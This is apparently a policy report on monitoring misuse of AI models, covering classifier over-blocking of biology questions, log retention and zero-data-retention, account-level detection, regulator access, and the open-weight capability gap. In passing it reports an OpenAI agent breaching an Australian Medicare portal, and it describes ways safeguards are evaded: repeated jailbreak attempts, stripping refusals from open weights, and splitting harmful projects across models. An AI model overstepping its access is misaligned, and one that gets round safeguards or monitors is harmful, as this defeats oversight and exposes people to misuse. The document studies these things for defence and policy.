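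The safety margin also blocks legitimate requests. Fable 5's classifiers activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch, but the effect was very uneven because Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at first. Silicon Canals complained that a model sold as a tool for scientific research could not explain what a prion is without handing the question to a weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

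In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which cut diverted requests by about 85% in its tests. Most questions about health and schoolwork now get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research, according to Anthropic.

Some blocking of harmless requests is hard to avoid because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one biology request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks nearly all the harmful ones and 5% of the rest. It would block about 500 harmless requests for each harmful one. Cutting these false alarms by 85% would still leave 75. More capable models may also need wider safety margins. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because it was more capable in cybersecurity than Fable 5, but with better classifiers it still blocked fewer harmless requests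 than Fable 5 had at launch.

### Is safety a property of the model at all?

Even a perfect classifier can only assess the content it receives, and the harmful part of a plan is often elsewhere. This is the main argument of *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal emails somebody to get them to click on a dangerous link. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The danger is in the web page behind the link, which isn't part of the model's input, so a developer could only make sure that a model never wrote a phishing email by stopping it from writing emails at all.

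The vulnerability finder has the same problem. Better training cannot fix it, because the missing information is about the user, not the text. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in the filters that email services already run.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads and speed limits, whereas people working on frontier AI usually assess the model apart from any specific use.

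In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model, while others belong in the wider system or the setting where people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, accepting that a model should refuse to produce sexual images of children because these are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

They originally made the same exception for non-consensual intimate images, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether someone has consented. They added, however, that refusing to generate any nudity may still be worthwhile. A developer can therefore prevent misuse without recognising it, as long as it is willing to turn away honest users too.

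A little algebra shows when that is worthwhile. Take a type of request where honest and harmful users look the same. Let *q* be the share that comes from people who mean harm, *H* the average harm from answering one of them, and *B* the average benefit from answering an honest user. The developer should block the whole type if

*qH* > (1 − *q*)*B*.

Suppose 1% of requests for a kind of email come from criminals, each email written for a criminal does $100 of harm, and each honest email is worth $5. Answering then does about $1 of harm and almost $5 of good per request, so the model should write the emails and leave it to spam filters to catch the criminals' ones.

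### When the ability itself is the problem

Biological weapons are the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor. They argued in 2024 that information about making pathogens was already on the internet, and that the real obstacles were getting materials, working safely in a laboratory and spreading the pathogen. They added that most of a terrorist's questions would be about general biology, so a model could reliably avoid helping only if it refused to assist with bioengineering at all.

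Later evidence weakens the point about the internet. The AI Security Institute compared its volunteers with people who had only the internet, so the 4.7-fold difference measures what the model added. The institute also found that the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about fixing failed experiments, which is the sort of practical help that Narayanan and Kapoor thought was missing. Even with that help, a terrorist would still need materials and equipment.

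Narayanan and Kapoor's point that beneficial and harmful uses overlap has held up better, and Anthropic makes it too. Scientists have to grow a live pathogen to make some vaccines, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom. Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5, much as Narayanan and Kapoor had said a developer would have to.

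The algebra explains why this could be reasonable for biology and absurd for emails. Suppose that only one in a million requests for detailed help with a dangerous virus comes from someone who means harm, but that helping that person has a 0.1% chance of causing an epidemic that does $1 trillion of damage. The average harm is then $1,000 per request. If an honest answer is worth $200, the developer should block them all. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

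If the developer verifies users and only one in 100 million requests from verified scientists is malicious, the expected harm falls to $10 and the developer should let the model answer. The decision therefore depends on who the user is, which the model cannot work out from the request. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a model cannot separate good uses from bad ones by itself, but a regulator can still require it to refuse both when a mistake would be catastrophic.

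### Resistance gives monitors time

Narayanan and Kapoor think spotting misuse afterwards is much easier than building safety into a model. An investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each request alone, and may be able to match them to an attack that has already happened. But when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, they had no reliable evidence of how well developers were detecting misuse this way.

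Safeguards make the investigator's job easier because they force an attacker to keep trying. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. If each attempt had the same chance of working, that chance would be about 7%, and a developer that closed the account after three attempts would cut the attacker's overall chance from 50% to about 19%. An attacker can open new accounts, but each one takes time and may leave another trace. FAR.AI describes the result as a race in which attackers may give up, attract security staff's attention, or find a more vulnerable model.

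Developers already combine blocking with monitoring. According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into those that Fable 5 should allow, monitor or block. Monitoring lets the company answer requests that it would otherwise have to refuse.

Monitoring adds protection only if it can catch misuse that the model's safeguards miss. Suppose a classifier stops 90% of harmful requests and a separate review catches 80% of the rest, so 2% escape both. But if the developer reviews only what the classifier flags, reviewers never see the requests it misses, and all 10% escape. A regulator should therefore ask whether anyone reviews accounts the classifier has never flagged.

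More resistance to misuse can also give society time to adapt. The AI Security Institute does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, partly because models with any given ability keep getting cheaper to build. But it argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can use a new ability before it becomes cheap for everyone else.

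### Which models could pass on resistance alone?

A regulator could approve a model on resistance alone if the model would add little to what people can already do, even after someone had removed its safeguards and given it good tools. Most small or specialised models would probably pass. For an open-weight release, the test should also cover versions that other people have retrained. But people can already use other AI models, so if one careless company releases a dangerous model, its competitors can truthfully say that theirs add nothing new. The regulator would have to decide whether to accept that argument or to measure every model against a fixed baseline.

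On present evidence, a regulator should not approve an open-weight model that would be dangerous without its safeguards. Trained refusals are cheap to remove, and a user can switch off any classifier that comes with the model. Filtering the training data is more promising, but undoing the filtering would have to cost far more than $100. It might if the model were much larger and the removed data were hard to obtain.

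A hosted model such as Fable 5 comes closer to resisting misuse by itself, especially if its developer blocks requests about a whole field. But the developer still needs usage records to know whether the safeguards are working. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic examined the researcher's examples, then reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained genuinely dangerous material. Without logs, Anthropic could have assessed only the examples the researcher chose to share.

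A vulnerability finder for security professionals could not be approved on the grounds that it resists misuse by itself, so the case for approving it would have to rest on monitoring or net benefit.

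## How much misuse of AI models can developers and regulators see?

Developers of hosted models can see a good deal of misuse, but nobody knows what share they catch. Regulators see far less and rely mostly on what developers tell them. In two public cases, the authorities heard about a problem only months after it began.

### Following one request

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 somebody asked Claude, the company's model, to help write a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The project concerned changes that make the virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such work could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

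Developers can see which account sent a request, but the account may reveal little about the person using it. Samar Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews what four large providers offer. All four link requests to an authenticated account, which Ansari distinguishes from full know-your-customer checks. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Your Papers, Please*, Anthropic asks for identity documents from only a "small subset" of users, whose accounts it has flagged but not banned.

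Anthropic found that requests like the one about chikungunya normally came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models. In other cases, the account belonged to a victim. One person who attacked European political parties and media used only stolen API keys, the codes that programs use to log in to a model, for a month, so the account records would have pointed to the keys' owners.

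Next, live classifiers check the text. They blocked the chikungunya requests, which led Anthropic to investigate. But a classifier that checks one exchange at a time cannot detect the purpose behind it. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that claimed to have only human users, and at least 25,000 users talked to them within two weeks. Claude's instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

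The developer needs stored logs to find a pattern like that, and most logs expire. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, according to Ansari. When Anthropic's systems flag a consumer conversation as a violation, the company keeps the conversation for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. The text of an unflagged conversation may already have been deleted if the police trace an attack to the model three months later.

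Some business customers have a stricter arrangement called zero data retention, under which the developer discards each request and answer after processing it. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew this option for its most capable models and began keeping their data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one works, and an espionage or extortion campaign may look harmless until someone views its requests together.

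Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, hospitals and law firms objected to the requirement, and that Microsoft restricted its own use of the models. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default, with a temporary exemption for eligible customers' internal business applications, so the headline overstates what Anthropic did. Live classifiers still check the exempt traffic.

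OpenAI and Anthropic are both developing systems that look for patterns across requests without letting their own staff see customers' conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing checks for these customers evaluate each interaction separately. OpenAI's planned replacement would send the company a narrow warning signal but not the conversation behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The customer can keep the data, or OpenAI can store it encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. The alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s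 Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

Whether these alerts are enough depends on who the attacker is. A bank whose login has been stolen has good reason to act on an alert, but if the customer is the one misusing the model, the alert goes to the culprit. OpenAI would still receive a signal, but without seeing the conversation it may struggle to tell an attack from a false alarm.

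Cloud resale splits the records among more companies. Customers can buy access to Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft as well as directly from Anthropic. When they use Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's cloud, the retained data stays in that cloud. In Bedrock's zero-retention mode, Amazon neither stores requests nor shares them with the model's developer, and it blocks requests to models that require retention. A regulator that asks only the developer for logs may therefore miss those held by the cloud provider.

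If an automated system flags a stored conversation, a person may read it. At Anthropic, only a small group of approved reviewers can read business customers' flagged conversations, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Reviewers can use context that a classifier lacks. For example, the chikungunya application suggested that civilians would do the research, but the work was planned for a military institute. This mismatch helped persuade Anthropic to investigate further, although its classifier had already blocked the requests.

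Anthropic then banned all the accounts it had connected to the platform and told government authorities and the other affected AI companies. The operator returned within days and was using new identities within weeks. Users of the platform also kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. Anthropic noticed the return and learned from the later activity that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal.

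Banned users also keep whatever the model has already produced. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local computers with a different model, so closing the account ended Claude's engineering help but did not stop the surveillance.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose that 100 of a service's 100 million conversations are malicious, and that a detector catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 99 malicious conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

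More generally, let *r* be the share of conversations that are malicious, *t* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest conversations that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is

*rt* / (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

When misuse is very rare and false alarms greatly outnumber correct flags, the share of flags that are correct is close to *rt*/*f*. Raising *t* from 99% to 100% would hardly change that share. For half the flags to be correct, *f* would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

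At five minutes per flag, reviewers would need more than 8,000 hours to read every flag, which is more than four years of full-time work for one person. A large company could afford that much review, but a popular service may handle 100 million conversations within days. Reviewers who see a thousand honest users for every attacker may also start to dismiss the real cases.

Misuse is much easier to detect by looking at whole accounts than at single conversations. Suppose the 100 million conversations come from 10 million accounts with ten conversations each, and ten of those accounts produced all 100 malicious conversations. If false alarms occur at random, an honest user will rarely trigger several.

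| Flagged conversations needed before a person reviews the account | Malicious accounts reviewed | Honest accounts reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | About 99,600 |
| Two | 10 | About 450 |
| Three | 10 | About 1 |

In practice, false alarms cluster among certain users, such as virologists and security testers, who may set them off every week. If 1,000 honest accounts belong to such people and the detector flags 30% of their conversations, about 620 will reach three flags. Reviewers would then find ten malicious accounts among roughly 630, which is still far better than one flag in a thousand.

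Identity checks can reduce that number. If the developer can confirm the identity and occupation of 95% of those 620 people, about 31 remain, and roughly one in four accounts that reach a reviewer is malicious. However, a genuine professional who misuses the model may escape review. A developer could limit this risk by giving verified users a higher threshold for review rather than an exemption.

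The account method also fails when one attacker spreads conversations over several accounts that nobody has connected. Identity checks help because they can show that two accounts belong to the same person. When Anthropic investigated a Russia-based group building software for attack drones, it found nine accounts, eight of which the group had used only for ordinary freelance work. A reviewer who saw only one of those eight would have had little reason to close it.

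Developers can also focus their searches on groups of users where misuse is more likely. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity connected with the state institutions of adversarial countries and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses. The base rate of misuse in such a group is much higher than one in a million, so even a mediocre detector would be useful. But the developer has to know which accounts belong to the group, and the researchers in Anthropic's published cases often hid their locations.

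### What developers' reports disclose

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud, surveillance and weapons development. Misuse can continue for weeks. For example, criminals who had stolen one customer's API key used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Detection may have come sooner, since these periods measure how long the activity lasted.

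The attacks were much faster. In one break-in, a group of data thieves stole data in bulk within hours of first getting access. In another, the thieves went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Monitoring that takes weeks can still stop the next attack by the same people, and there is more time to detect a long weapons project. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, before Anthropic closed its accounts.

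Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). These totals are hard to interpret because they cover all kinds of violations, including use from countries where the company does not operate. For a study of cyberattackers' methods, Anthropic selected 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose these accounts because it had enough detail about them.

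Users banned by Anthropic filed 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025, and the company reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of appeals and 0.1% of all bans. The share of mistaken bans could be higher, since some wrongly banned users don't appeal and Anthropic judges the appeals itself.

OpenAI counts networks rather than individual accounts, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) put the total at more than 40 since February 2024. Its case studies show that a company that hosts a model can learn a lot about how people misuse it. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), people running a covert influence operation asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which revealed how they tried to keep the operation hidden. But one company's logs may contain only part of a scheme. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models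 at different stages of their work.

None of these figures is a detection rate, because nobody knows how much misuse went undetected. A company that bans twice as many accounts may have twice as many attackers or a better detector. For example, Anthropic's reports of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports, rose from 613 items in the first half of 2025 to 5,005 in the second. For the first period, Anthropic described matching uploads against known images. For the second, it also mentioned classifiers, which can find new images. Better detection could explain much of the rise.

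An absence of reported cases is just as ambiguous. Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Fable or Mythos models, and it was distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model. Strong safeguards may have driven attackers to weaker models, as Anthropic believes happened with the bird flu researcher. The company may also have missed misuse of the stronger ones.

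Outside leads could help estimate how much misuse a developer misses. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), by OpenAI, reports that the company began investigating a scam operation in Cambodia after the messaging service WhatsApp alerted it. If, for example, WhatsApp knew of 20 scam groups that used ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already found eight of them independently, OpenAI's detection rate for such groups would be about 40%. That estimate would be too high if the groups WhatsApp notices are also the easiest for OpenAI to notice. Still, a regulator could ask for such a comparison, and a developer could supply it without revealing how its detectors work.

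### What regulators can see

Much of what governments learn about misuse comes from developers. Anthropic gives information about misuse to the authorities "where appropriate", which leaves much of the decision to the company. The law requires some reports, mainly about serious incidents. For example, developers send reports required by California to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and those required by the EU's rules for the most capable models to the EU's AI Office. But a regulator that receives only reports of serious incidents will not learn how many attempts at misuse a developer catches, or whether that number is falling.

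Regulators also have difficulty checking the information they receive. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found no mechanism for independent verification in California's or New York's law on frontier models. They studied models that companies use internally, but the same gap matters for models that customers use. They contrast AI with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data in real time.

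As far as public documents show, no AI regulator can search a developer's usage records directly. Police and intelligence agencies can legally demand data about particular accounts. Anthropic, which reports only ranges, received 0 to 99 national security requests from the US government in 2024, covering 0 to 99 accounts. An agency can also ask a company to preserve data for 90 days, but that request alone does not entitle the agency to see the data. These powers help an investigator who already has a suspect, but they don't help a regulator find out how many accounts have probed hospital networks this month.

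A regulator can't fill the gap from published information either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, although the researchers had changed the indicators and the set of companies. The subjects the companies disclosed least about included how people use the models after release and the effects of that use.

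A small staff could check a developer's decisions. If inspectors randomly sampled 300 flagged cases that the developer had dismissed, and found that every dismissal was right, they could be 95% confident that the developer was wrong in fewer than about 1% of the cases it dismissed. At an hour per case, one person could review the sample in about two months.

Misuse that the detector never flagged is far harder to find. In the earlier example, the detector missed one malicious conversation among nearly 100 million. An inspector who read a million unflagged conversations at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it. The regulator would do better to plant test cases, as suggested earlier, or to compare the developer's records with leads from other sources. Either would require access to the developer's records and staff who understand the attacks.

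Governments can learn of AI incidents months after they happen. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age (November 2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach involved a model misbehaving rather than a person misusing one. OpenAI may also have taken some of those three months to understand what had happened, so the delay does not show how long the company knew about the breach before the government did.

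OpenAI flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations about eight months before the shooting but did not share that information outside the company, so a better classifier would not have helped.

We cannot infer the usual delay from these two cases, because they became public only because they were serious. But they suggest that a monitoring condition should set separate deadlines for detecting misuse and for reporting it. The regulator would also need to see some of the cases that a company decided not to report. Otherwise, it would learn of another case like Tumbler Ridge only after an attack.

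### How ready the tools are

Ansari rated twenty tools for governing AI models in use and gave fifteen the top rating, "currently deployable", which means that at least one major provider already sells or uses the underlying technology. Because a tool can earn this rating without being reliable enough for a regulator, Ansari also assessed each tool against twelve types of adversary, combining three levels of skill with four roles, such as an ordinary user or a company that runs the model.

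The table lists the thirteen tools most directly relevant to monitoring misuse. The last column leaves out adversaries to whom a tool does not apply.

| Tool | Readiness | Adversary types it handles adequately |
|---|---|---|
| Linking requests to an authenticated account | Now | 2 of 6 |
| Counting each customer's usage | Now | 3 of 6 |
| Recording which region served a request | Now | 2 of 6 |
| Filtering or blocking answers | Now | 2 of 12 |
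| Inspecting a model's written reasoning | Now | 2 of 12 |
| Controlling which customers get access | Now | 3 of 6 |
| Limiting how fast a customer can send requests | Now | 2 of 6 |
| Suspending or revoking a running deployment | Now | 2 of 9 |
| Using secure hardware to prove which model ran | 2–3 years | 2 of 9 |
| Classifying use from a model's internal activity | 2–3 years | 0 of 8 |
| Attaching a hardware-backed certificate to each answer | 5–10 years | 0 of 9 |
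| Proving mathematically that a model produced an answer | 5–10 years | 0 of 3 |
| Measuring the power each request uses | Speculative | 0 of 6 |

The ratings involve judgement. A second person re-rated seven of the twenty tools, agreed exactly on five, and rated the other two, including inspection of a model's reasoning, one step more cautiously. But the broad pattern is plausible. Existing tools work best when the company running the model cooperates and the user is not very skilled. Ansari found no tool adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

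Ansari does not rate several steps in the chikungunya case: analysis across many conversations, human review, and reports of misuse to the authorities. Developers already do all three, so the limits are how long a company keeps its data, how many reviewers it employs and what it decides to report, rather than the technology.

Most of the tools that would help a regulator check a developer's claims are among the least ready for use. Secure hardware could confirm that a particular model produced an answer, but none of the four providers offers this through its ordinary model service. Even if they did, the regulator would still have to send people to examine a developer's records to find out whether the developer had disclosed every account it flagged.

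## Do people who misuse AI have to use a monitored model?

A developer can only detect misuse that passes through its own service. The SEC faced a similar limit with bitcoin, and asked whether a manipulator would probably have to trade on the monitored market. The equivalent question for AI is whether someone who wants to do harm would probably have to use a hosted model whose developer keeps and checks records. They would if the task is too hard for any model they could download. In 2026 the best downloadable models were roughly four to seven months behind the best hosted ones at hacking, which is the best-measured kind of misuse.

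### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail hosted ones by finding a hosted model that scores about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, did this for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as hosted models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a hosted model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. For most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

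Other measurements of the gap between open and closed models are similar. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model's hacking ability was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Lee and Barry (2026) studied its successor, GLM-5.3, for the research group Epoch AI and found a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability (*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*). The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months. In general ability, Edwards and Emberson (2026) put the average gap since January at four months (*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*).

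A few months can make a large difference to what a model can do. CAISI gave models 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and scored how powerful an attack they could build from each. It also tested them on 285 security puzzles.

| Model | Score for building attacks | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
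| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI switched off the hosted models' external safeguards for these tests, so the scores measure the models' capabilities, not how they would respond to an ordinary customer.

The best hosted models have improved a lot since then. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models broke into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time. The gap may therefore be wider now than in the summer, at least until the next strong open-weight release.

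There is much less evidence about biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI that put GLM-5.2 a few months behind in biology too. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than US models did, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

### Monitoring matters most inside the gap

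Suppose the first hosted model with a dangerous ability is released in January, and the first open-weight model with that ability is released in July. Until July, an attacker who needs the ability has to use a hosted service, where the developer may notice. After July, an attacker who worries about getting caught can download the open-weight model instead. The hosted service's logs still record people who don't take that precaution.

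This may already have happened with some kinds of hacking. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that by September GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Lee and Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 was still weaker than Mythos Preview, since six or seven months before GLM-5.3's announcement in August is January or February, earlier than Mythos Preview's release in April.

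But an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the attack, even if hosted models are far better. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before users receive the update. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use those fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

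A regulator that approves a hosted model because its misuse can be monitored should therefore name the abilities it is worried about, and review the approval once an open-weight model has them. It need not withdraw the hosted model at that point, because attackers could switch to the open-weight one and withdrawal might mainly hurt defenders. The monitoring would be a weaker reason for approval, but the hosted model would also add less risk.

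Many attackers use hosted models even when they don't have to, as the bans by Anthropic and OpenAI show. Convenience is probably one reason. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts that model at 320 billion parameters, which is far too many for an ordinary laptop. Tse and colleagues argue that misuse of the largest open-weight models is concentrated among people with a lot of computing power and expertise. Price is less of an obstacle. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with comparable Claude models. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open-weight model.

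### Would a new model make existing monitoring less useful?

The SEC also asked whether a new fund would become the main influence on prices in the market that was supposed to help monitor it. An AI regulator could ask whether a new model would make dangerous abilities so much easier to get elsewhere that the regulator could no longer learn much from the records of existing services.

A new hosted model with good records would mostly move misuse from one monitored service to another. If its records were poor, it might attract attackers from better-monitored services. An open-weight model would change little if it were no better than the models people could already download, but if it matched the best hosted model, attackers would no longer need a monitored service.

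The regulator might misread a drop in the number of people caught misusing a model. Suppose a developer had been catching 100 hackers a month, and that number fell to 50 after the release of a strong open-weight model. The developer's monitoring might have deterred the other 50, or they might have switched to the open-weight model. If the drop were limited to tasks that the open-weight model does well, the regulator should suspect that they had switched.

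### Why nobody can monitor or recall published weights

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, they can run it without contacting the developer. For example, CAISI, a US government agency, downloaded the Chinese company's model GLM-5.2 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and tested it on servers it controlled. CAISI could therefore spend weeks asking the model to build attacks without sending the company any requests.

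The developer cannot recall or update the copies. Safeguards do not reliably last either. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can remove them and publish the altered model for people who lack the skill to do it themselves.

Some signals remain:

- **Watermarks.** A developer can try to train a model to leave a hidden statistical pattern in its output. This helps only if an investigator gets hold of the output, and Bengio and colleagues warn that people can remove or forge such marks. A related technique, fingerprinting, can show which model an altered copy came from, but not who is using it.
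- **Checks on public hosts.** Websites that share models can look for copies altered to do harm, and companies that run open-weight models for customers can check requests much as a developer would. Cloud companies that only rent out computers may know who the customer is without seeing what they ask the model. Ansari cites work arguing that rules aimed only at the largest cloud companies would miss much of the use of open-weight models.
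- **Abuse of similar hosted models.** If criminals use a hosted model to write a new kind of scam, others are probably trying the same thing with downloaded models. This can tell a regulator what to look for but not how common it is, because the people who use a hosted model may be the less careful ones.

Public hosts may also see less of this misuse over time. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware trailed the best models by a year or less.

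The remaining signals may help the police after a crime or help defenders learn about a new method. They rarely identify a person who is still preparing an attack, and nobody can use them to cut off access to a downloaded model. In one area, people who misuse AI already prefer open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

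### Dividing the work among several models

Even an attacker who needs the best hosted model may not have to reveal anything harmful to its developer. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed that a person can split a harmful project among several models, sending the difficult parts to the strongest model as harmless-looking requests and the openly harmful parts to a weaker model with fewer safeguards. The combination succeeded at harmful tasks much more often than either model did alone.

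This also weakens monitoring inside the gap. The attacker still has to use a hosted model, so the SEC's condition is met, but the developer's records may contain only ordinary programming questions. A better classifier would not help much, because the requests themselves are ordinary.

If the parts went to several hosted models, the developers could learn more by combining their records. Suppose one user in a million is an attacker, and an attack requires three requests, each to a different company. Each request is ten times as common among attackers as among honest users. A company that sees one request can raise its estimate of the chance that the user is an attacker only to about 1 in 100,000. If the companies can tell that all three requests came from the same person, the chance is about 1 in 1,000, which would not justify a ban but might justify a closer look. This last figure assumes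 that the requests are unrelated among honest users, though a security professional might easily make all three.

One company's monitoring is therefore more useful if other companies share what they know. But if the attacker uses a downloaded model for the openly harmful part, no company has a record of that part to share.

### What companies share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Companies also warn one another about particular cases. WhatsApp alerted OpenAI to a scam operation, and Anthropic gave a warning when it found the platform behind the chikungunya request.

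These arrangements are much weaker than the agreements the SEC required, which let investigators obtain another market's trading and customer records. As far as public documents show, AI companies mostly send each other warnings about misuse they have already detected. An investigator at one company has no established right to ask another whether a suspicious customer has an account there.

Warnings are useful when someone has been caught at one company and opens an account at another. They don't help when a project is divided between services, because no company has recognised any misuse to warn the others about. The companies would need a way to tell that accounts on different services belong to the same person. They could, for example, compare scrambled payment details for accounts that each of them already finds mildly suspicious. A regulator could make this a condition of approval, but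 the sharing would still cover only the companies that took part. Z.ai and DeepSeek, which develop the open-weight models in AISI's tests, were not members of the Forum when it announced the agreement.

### How much misuse would the authorities hear about?

A regulator can estimate the value of monitoring by multiplying the share of misuse that passes through monitored services, the chance that a developer recognises it, and the chance that the authorities learn of it in time to act. Suppose 90% of attempts pass through monitored services, developers recognise 60% of those, and the authorities learn of half the recognised cases in time. The authorities would then learn of 27% of all attempts in time (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5).

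If a strong open-weight model comes out and the share passing through monitored services falls to 30%, the result is 9%, even though the developers monitor just as well as before.

| Share passing through monitored services | Developer recognises it | Authorities hear in time | Attempts the authorities can act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 50% | 27% |
| 30% | 60% | 50% | 9% |
| 30% | 95% | 95% | 27% |
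| 30% | 100% | 100% | 30% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how hard it is to make up for a low share. Even perfect monitoring would reach only 30%. To get back to 27%, developers would have to recognise 95% of the misuse they could see, and the authorities would have to hear about 95% of that in time.

The fall could also weaken deterrence. The attacker in the earlier example, who stood to gain $200,000 and lose $1 million, would give up if the chance of conviction were above 20%. If every case the authorities heard about in time led to a conviction, a 27% chance would deter this attacker but a 9% chance would not.

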